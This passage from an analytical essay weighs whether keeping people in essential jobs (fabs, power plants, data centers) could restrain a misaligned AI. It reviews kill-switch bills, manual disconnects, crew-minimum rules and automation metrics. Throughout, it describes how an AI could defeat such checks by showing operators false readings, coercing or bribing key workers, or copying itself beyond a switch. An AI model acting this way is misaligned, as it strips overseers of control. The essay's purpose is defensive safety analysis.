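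A rough calculation shows how this could apply to people. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size in a sunny place would average about 25 kilowatts, enough to run 25 robots at one kilowatt each. If land were scarce, an AI that cared only about production would use that land to feed a person only if the person's work was worth more than that of 25 robots. Land would not be scarce at first, because the AI could build in deserts and other places people don't need. The comparison would matter once its industry had filled those places.

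Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system doesn't solve this problem, because a superintelligent AI would spare Earth's sunlight only if its goals favored doing so. Some people expect the AI to leave Earth alone because it could still take nearly all the Sun's energy. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, which Yudkowsky compares to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. He argues that Arnault won't give a particular stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

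The analogy rebuts the claim that plentiful resources alone would protect people, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no wish to spare them. Yudkowsky himself calculates that human bodies need only about 800 gigawatts in total, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough, as Greenblatt also thinks. Whether the AI would have that preference depends on how training shaped its goals, and the theory of comparative advantage can't predict that.

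One of Carlsmith's readers gave a different reason for optimism, which is that violent takeovers are much rarer than the differences in people's values would suggest. This is good evidence that different goals don't always lead to war. But people need one another's work, and no group is strong enough to replace everyone else. An AI that controlled enough capable robots would have neither of these reasons for restraint.

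## Keeping people in essential physical jobs as a safeguard

Governments could try to keep AI dependent on human labor by reserving some essential jobs for people, so that power plants, chip factories or data centers could not run without human workers. No government appears to have done this to restrain AI, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for it. Some proposals and existing rules come close, though most have other aims, such as preventing accidents or protecting employment.

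### Proposals to keep machines out of some work

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in August 2026 that societies set aside "Human Reserved" jobs, which people would keep even if machines could do them. According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), people would keep some of these jobs permanently and others temporarily, for example to help factory workers too close to retirement to start a new career. Gates also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, so that companies gain less by replacing people.

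Gates wants to protect employment, and he considers childcare and jury service among the work best suited to people. AI systems can run without either. Similarly, Binder argues that an automated economy could grow just as fast even if AI could not replace babysitters. The jobs people most want to keep may therefore give them the least leverage over AI.

A personal essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, goes much further. It proposes barring AI from robot bodies, aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, and warns that even fixed robots in car factories could be dangerous if people did not fully control them. This ban would keep AI dependent on people for most physical work. Taken literally, it would also require human drivers for thousands of mining trucks that now drive themselves.

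A narrower idea is to limit self-copying. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance." Their proposal covered only AI systems, but a similar rule could require human workers to complete every new robot factory. The requirement for assistance matters more than the one for approval, because an AI that had taken over could proceed without approval but would still need the workers.

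Proposals for critical infrastructure mostly reserve decisions for people, rather than physical work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "human-only" service zones and calls for keeping critical infrastructure under human jurisdiction. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) would let AI handle routine operation while a person stands ready to override it, and would pass control to a person before any decision that could cause major harm. These measures could prevent many accidents, but an AI that can operate the equipment itself does not depend on the person who approves its actions.

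### Switches and disconnects

US lawmakers have focused on shutting AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large AI developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earn at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, an AI sabotaged an instruction to stop or gained unauthorized access to its own model weights, the numbers that define it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

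Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also make developers install a kill switch. He tried to fast-track the bill in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

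Under both bills, the company would operate the switch, which could work if the company noticed the problem and still controlled the servers. The switch would do much less against an AI that had copied itself elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

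Cutting the electricity is more direct. To prevent blackouts, a 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator remotely disconnect data centers when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News. An AI that controlled the grid operator's computers could block or reverse the command, so a disconnect meant to restrain AI would need a switch that someone opens and locks by hand, with no motor that software can operate. Utility crews already lock switches open while they repair power lines.

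Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, mainly to protect firefighters. Data-center companies often design their buildings so that the electrical code doesn't require one, because pressing it by mistake can shut down a whole room. The technology is simple, but deciding who may use it and when is harder. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) raises the same concern about the kill switches that lawmakers want.

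### Three rules that keep people at work

Some industries already have to employ people their owners might prefer to do without. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum crews for control rooms. As of 2025, the rule requires two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on each shift at a site with one running reactor. One of them must be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must also be in the control room.

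Staffing the four posts costs little compared with what a reactor earns. Each post needs about five people, so the four need about 20, and at roughly $120,000 each, their pay comes to about $2.4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the crew's pay is less than 1 percent of its revenue.

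The rule has lasted four decades, but the NRC has allowed exceptions. It accepted a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. In May 2025 the president signed an executive order requiring the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months.

The rule on train crews has been more contested. In 2013 an oil train that its only crew member had parked for the night rolled away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two people on most trains in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying the evidence didn't support it. A federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

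The 2024 rule has exceptions for some small railroads, and other railroads can apply to use one-person crews if they submit a risk assessment. The direct cost is low because nearly all trains on the large freight railroads already had two-person crews. But the rule prevents railroads from saving money by removing one crew member, and several railroads challenged it in court.

Dockworkers won protection from full automation by striking. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers may introduce partly automated machines under certain conditions, and press reports said that employers who did so would have to hire more workers.

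The union wanted to protect its members' jobs. The ban on full automation may not reduce output much, since the International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. But the contract expires in September 2030, and losing the protection even once could have lasting effects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, point out that companies redesign ports and warehouses around machines, which makes it very hard to return the work to people.

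### When a worker can restrain an AI

A rule can keep someone at work without giving that person any power over the machines. A freight train can run without its second crew member, so railroads depend on that person only because the law requires it. Gates's idea has the same weakness, because it would reserve jobs that robots could already do. After a takeover, an AI could ignore the law and use the robots. To keep an AI dependent on people, a rule would also have to keep capable robots out of these workplaces or stop companies from building them.

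Workers also need to be free to refuse. US law lets the president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers the country, though President Biden declined to do this during the 2024 port strike. In December 2022, Congress imposed a contract on railroad workers to prevent a strike. Nuclear operators have more freedom in one respect. They can shut down a reactor they judge unsafe, and federal rules forbid employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns.

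Finally, workers have to know when to refuse, but no instrument shows them what an AI intends. Nuclear operators do have instruments that show when a reactor is overheating, and the operators at Three Mile Island still misread theirs.

These cases suggest that a job restrains an AI only if no other person or machine can quickly take over the work, and if the worker is free to refuse and can tell when to do so.

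An AI with access to a grid operator's data and controls could replace the operator by issuing the commands itself. Operators also have limited freedom to refuse power, because a badly chosen disconnection could black out homes and hospitals. They can see how much power a data center draws but not what it is computing, and an AI that had broken into their software could show them false readings. A substation crew with a hand-operated switch would be harder to replace, but someone would still need to tell them when to act.

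Chip fab engineers are hard to replace because some of their skills take years to learn. They can resign, but if only a few people had a critical skill, an AI could threaten or bribe each of them. Engineers would also struggle to tell when to refuse work, because a chip looks the same whether a hospital or a misaligned AI will use it. Even if they did refuse, it would take years to stop an AI that only needed to keep its existing chips running.

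A data-center technician takes much less time to train, so an AI could more easily hire a replacement. If a technician refused to make repairs, the number of working chips would fall only slowly. But a technician with access to a manual disconnect could shut down the whole building within minutes, and the AI would then need someone on site to reconnect it. The technician still can't see what the servers are doing, and the AI may have copies elsewhere.

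All three would do better on the last part if they worked with people who monitor the AI's behavior. A monitor could send a warning that the AI could not forge, such as a code that exists only on paper and is carried by a messenger. The technician could also have orders to cut the power if a scheduled all-clear did not arrive. This would protect against an AI that blocked the warning, but an ordinary delay could also cause a shutdown.

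Requiring more than one refusal would reduce false alarms. Suppose 20 people in separate posts can each help to stop an AI. During a real takeover, each has a 10 percent chance of recognizing it and refusing. In a normal year, each has a 1 percent chance of refusing by mistake. The people act independently:

| Refusals needed to stop the AI | Chance of stopping a real takeover | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a normal year |
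|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 18% |
| Two | 61% | 1.7% |
| Three | 32% | 0.1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because an AI that showed all 20 workers the same false readings could fool them all at once. The posts would protect people better if the workers had different sources of information.

The people in these jobs also need practice. Nuclear operators, for example, have to pass an operating test every year. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, warns that a nominal power to override an AI does not guarantee control, which organizations have to exercise and maintain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people could keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system long after stopping it had become impractical. After ten years of watching robots do all the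 work, a technician might still have the key to the disconnect switch but not know how to run anything after using it.

### The pressure to automate

Keeping people in these jobs could mean giving up large benefits. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he thinks full automation could make that output possible within a decade or so. Robots could also take over dangerous work, including some of the maintenance and mining that a safeguard might reserve for people.

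The economic cost depends mostly on how much work the rule covers. At the extreme, Gates told Axios he could imagine societies reserving 40 percent of jobs at first. If people had to do 40 percent of the work behind each unit of physical output, production could grow only 2.5-fold (1/0.4) before it ran out of workers. Reserving a few posts per site would cost far less. Staffing ten posts around the clock at a 100-megawatt data center would take about 50 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year, while the building and its chips cost several billion.

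Competition would put pressure on even an inexpensive rule. In the 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman predicted strong economic incentives to let AIs run whole companies, partly because those companies could operate much faster than ones run by people. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, he argues, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from getting the technology, and he expects that "someone would say yes."

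His argument is strongest against a rule that blocks growth. Suppose a rival without the rule doubles its output every year, reaching eight times its starting output after three years. A country with the rule that started at the same output but took 13 months to double it would reach 6.8 times, and might accept the difference in exchange for safety. If the rule held the country to 2.5 times, it would be much harder to defend, especially if the country feared its rival's army.

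Cotra expects regulation to delay the AI industry's automation by a couple of years at most. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that if suppliers automated too slowly, AI companies could try to take over those parts of the production chain themselves. Reserving jobs for people would be a new obstacle, and her forecast doesn't show that it would fail. But if her forecast is right, a government that waited until robots could do the work would probably be too late. The train crew rule took eight years from proposal to adoption, and it protected jobs that already existed.

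An AI could also get around a rule while appearing to obey it, by deceiving or coercing the people in the reserved jobs. Companies might also satisfy the rule with workers who had almost nothing to do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a kill-switch law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety," with companies doing only what the government required. That risk seems at least as great for a rule that counts people, because an inspector can check that workers are present more easily than that the plant needs them.

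### Where a rule might hold

The best reply to Binder is that a safeguard would not have to cover the whole economy. Advanced chip production depends on a few suppliers, mostly in the United States and countries friendly to it. If the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States reserved key jobs at those suppliers for people, a country that let robots replace its workers would still need chips from factories that people could stop.

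Export controls suggest that this could work for some years. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its EUV chipmaking machines to China since 2019. China responded by trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The controls have delayed China, but they have also given it a strong reason to become independent. Reserving essential jobs for people could likewise delay any country, company or AI that resented depending on them, while giving it a strong reason to end that dependence.

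Concentrating the safeguard on a few sites also makes the workers easier to coerce. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could use a rule protecting exactly those people's jobs to identify whom to target. Governments could reduce this danger by training more people for each job than the sites needed and spreading them among several countries. But the extra workers would make it easier to replace someone who refused to cooperate, unless they refused too.

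Reserved jobs also have a deeper limit, because the law would require human labor after technology had removed the need for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their labor, taxes and military service. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model of bargaining between people and a more capable AI. It finds that institutions can protect people by making conflict costly only while:

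*D* + *C* > *S*

Here *D* is the AI's dependence on people, *C* is what the AI would lose in a conflict with them, and *S* is the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10 percent of total output. If an AI would lose 8 percent by doing without them and 4 percent by fighting them, the condition holds, because 8 + 4 is more than 10. If robots cut *D* to 3 percent, the condition fails, because 3 + 4 is less than 10, unless people can raise *C* enough to make up the difference. Reserving a job for people helps only if it keeps *D* high in practice, which requires that no capable replacements be available.

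Some people think an AI would choose to keep depending on human workers. Severe solar storms or electromagnetic pulses could disable robots and control systems, and people might be better at improvising repairs, so an AI could keep some people as insurance. But it might need only a few, or it could store shielded spare robots instead.

Even if reserving jobs for people eventually stopped working as a safeguard, the delay would be valuable. If researchers had a 10 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to detect and correct misaligned goals, four extra years would give them about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴). The safeguard would be worth less if companies used those years only to build more capable AI. It would also have to delay the robots, because if a rule only kept people on the payroll while robot production continued for four more years, the AI would be better prepared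 to replace them.

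## Measuring how far AI still depends on human labor

A government that reserved essential jobs for people would need to know how close machines were to replacing them. Cotra has suggested estimating how much an industry would produce if everyone in it left, or counting the people AI systems still need. Nobody seems to have done either for the whole AI production stack, though several organizations collect data that would help.

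### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra writes in another Planned Obsolescence post that output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if all the people disappeared. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but the tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. She calls a sector adequate once its machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a person's help makes a strong program play worse.

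The table shows what these grades could look like for chip production. The numbers are invented, and output with both people and AI is always 100.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and AI make each other more productive. Parity can't come before adequacy, because until adequacy, losing the people would be a total loss, and losing the AI can't be a larger one. For chips, "losing the AI" has to mean losing the AI systems and the robots they control, not the lithography machines, because nobody can make a modern chip without those.

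AI production is not adequate today. Without people, a data center with its own power supply could keep producing some output for years, but it would be using up what they had left behind. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI is stricter than adequacy because it requires AI systems to keep making copies indefinitely.

It will be hard to tell when a sector becomes adequate. Cotra says she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research is already adequate, because no company would hand all its research to AI systems that could only just manage it. Testing AI production would be harder still. A mine could send its staff home for a week, but it would still get power and spare parts from places staffed by people, so the test would make the mine look more independent than it is.

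Cotra applies the three grades to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the production milestones would then depend mainly on putting AI to work in enough places and building enough actuators.

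Published estimates of when AI could automate production are much rougher than those for AI research. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from a company that makes AI research tools, reports that Cotra expects parity in AI research in early 2030. It suggests that the whole production chain could be automated by "perhaps 2032," but does not attribute that date to her. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate 40 possible futures, and in most of them AI does 99 percent of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent model for mines, power plants and fabs.

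Supremacy in AI production would come too late to be a useful warning. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### Counting the people AI needs

Adequacy could also come too late. A production stack that needed 10,000 people would fall short of it, as would one that needed 30 million, because neither could run without them. But an AI could coerce or recruit 10,000 people much more easily. Cotra therefore asks how many people could "drop dead today without affecting the AIs." She wants someone to map the whole stack, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many people it needs.

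Spending offers a rough check on her guess that the number is now in the tens of millions. Wiblin estimates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that companies will invest about $600 billion in AI equipment and buildings this year. Nearly all of that money becomes pay or profit somewhere along the supply chain. An average worker produces about $180,000 a year in the United States and about $30,000 worldwide, so the spending would support between three million and 20 million full-time jobs. The true figure is probably toward the lower end, because chip companies make unusually large profits per employee.

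The number of people AI needs could be larger than the number of jobs it pays for. If a copper mine sells 1 percent of its output to the AI industry, those sales pay for 1 percent of its miners, who could not run the mine alone. On the other hand, much of the industry's spending is on expansion, and AI would not need most of the construction workers just to keep running.

Any count of the workers AI depends on would also have to define where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A count that included the farmers and doctors who support the essential workers could be several times larger than one that stopped at power plant workers. Both would be useful, the smaller for showing whom an AI would need to control and the larger for showing how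 much of society it would have to keep going.

### How quickly the number could fall

Suppose the AI production stack needs 30 million people today. The number of halvings that would bring this down to 10,000 is:

log₂(30,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 11.6

This would take about 12 years if the number halved every year, and about 23 if it halved every two years. Getting from 10,000 to 1,000 would take another 3.3 halvings.

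The number probably won't fall so steadily, and at first it may not fall at all. OpenAI told the White House that its data center and energy projects would need tens of thousands of additional tradespeople, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI* (2025). The main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research center CSIS. If the labor needed per unit of output halved every year but output doubled, the total would stay the same. Wiblin says that the number of machines that print chips is growing by about 20 percent a year. If the whole stack grew at that rate while the labor per unit halved every year, the total would take nearly 16 years to fall to 10,000 people, instead of 12.

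Some tasks are also much harder to automate than others. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb for software tasks on which AI succeeds half the time overall. AI always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle third, so a company still needs people for the tasks AI never completes. METR's Thomas Kwa writes that doubling the length of the tasks AI can do does not double the degree of automation (Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*). He says some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. These observations come from software, but repairing a pump in a power plant probably demands at least as much reliability.

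An example shows how this could distort the trend. Suppose machines can replace 29.5 million of the 30 million people, and the number of those still needed halves every year. The other 500,000 do odd jobs at scattered sites that no robot can handle. After six years, AI would need about 960,000 people in total, and full independence might seem only a few years away. After ten years, it would still need about 530,000, compared with 29,000 if the number needed for every kind of work had halved each year.

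The number could then drop suddenly if someone built a robot that could do the odd jobs. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots may become able to do the harder physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays together. A long plateau would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe from replacement.

### Signs to watch

Until somebody counts the people, less direct measures can give some idea of how far automation has gone:

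| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots built per year | Whether robots that fit into human workplaces are spreading | Buyers may want them for research or publicity |
| Hand dexterity | Whether robots could do delicate repairs | A robot may pass a short test and fail in a real plant |
| Hours between repairs | How much maintenance the robots themselves need | Robots last longer on light work, and people may still do the repairs |
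| Staff per fab or power plant | Whether each site needs fewer people | Payrolls leave out contractors and suppliers |
| Longest unattended operation | How long people could stay away | The record may be luck, or depend on large stocks of parts and fuel |

Lee calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine." If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role working alongside specialized machines. Cotra agrees that humanoids are special, but she would count any automation of the stack, whether by a humanoid or a machine bolted to the floor. If machines of some kind were not taking over more of the work, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected.

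Lee's sign seems better for judging when AI could do without people altogether, because humanoids could take over the odd jobs that specialized machines don't do. Cotra's is better for tracking the fall in the number of people AI needs from millions to thousands, much of which could happen without humanoids.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. If this continued, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security work. Production of those reached about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten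 months, while production of robot arms was taking about eight years to double.

Expansion by parts suppliers might give an earlier warning than robot shipments. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Suppliers would have to expand before robot makers could produce many more than that. New robot factories would be visible too, since they take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

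Dexterity tests have become outdated quickly. Benjie Holson, the roboticist Brooks quoted on robots' precision, set 15 household challenges that he expected to take years. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. In January Holson published harder ones, such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. Even the two tasks he labeled "long horizon" take a person no more than five minutes, according to Lee's publication Understanding AI, while a repair at a power plant can take all day.

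Results also depend on where the test takes place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots succeeded 89.4 percent of the time when handling objects in simulation, but only 12 percent of the time on real household tasks. Cotra suggests asking instead whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which mass production might solve; if not, engineers would still need to discover how to build one.

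Records for unattended operation also need careful reading, because they can reflect luck. Suppose 100 automated plants each run for an average of ten days before something random requires a person. The longest run would last about 52 days, and the plant's owner might well announce it as a record, but one plant in ten would stop within about a day. Those early stops would matter much more to an AI that depended on all 100 plants, so a useful survey would report how long nine plants out of ten could keep running.

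### Who collects the data

Most of the available data covers robots or the people who write AI software. The research organization Epoch AI published Denain and Rivière's production estimates, along with a series of forecasting questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate report, it assessed how well autonomous robots perform particular tasks, leaving out robots that follow a fixed script, which are the large majority of industrial robots in use. This makes sense for studying what AI can do, but Cotra's map would need the scripted robots too, because they also reduce the number of people a factory needs.

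CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses job advertisements from 2010 to February 2026 to estimate how many people in the United States design, train and deploy AI systems. Most of these people do the work described in AI research milestones. The estimate does not include the chip factory technicians, miners and power plant operators who keep the hardware running.

Companies publish some staffing figures, but these don't show which workers are essential. TSMC's, for example, leave out the toolmakers' engineers who work in its fabs. Nobody appears to publish how many people the whole AI stack needs, how soon production would stop without them, or how long it would take to train replacements. There is also no public record, across many sites, of how often someone has to step in when an automated machine fails.

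Some of this data would be fairly easy to collect. A power plant or fab could log every occasion in a month when someone touched a machine, what the person did and how long the job could have waited. Repeating this each year at a sample of sites would show whether machines were taking over the urgent work or only the routine work. Companies might object to revealing how they operate. Publishing only totals would be safer, because detailed records could show an AI whom to target, as a list of reserved jobs could.
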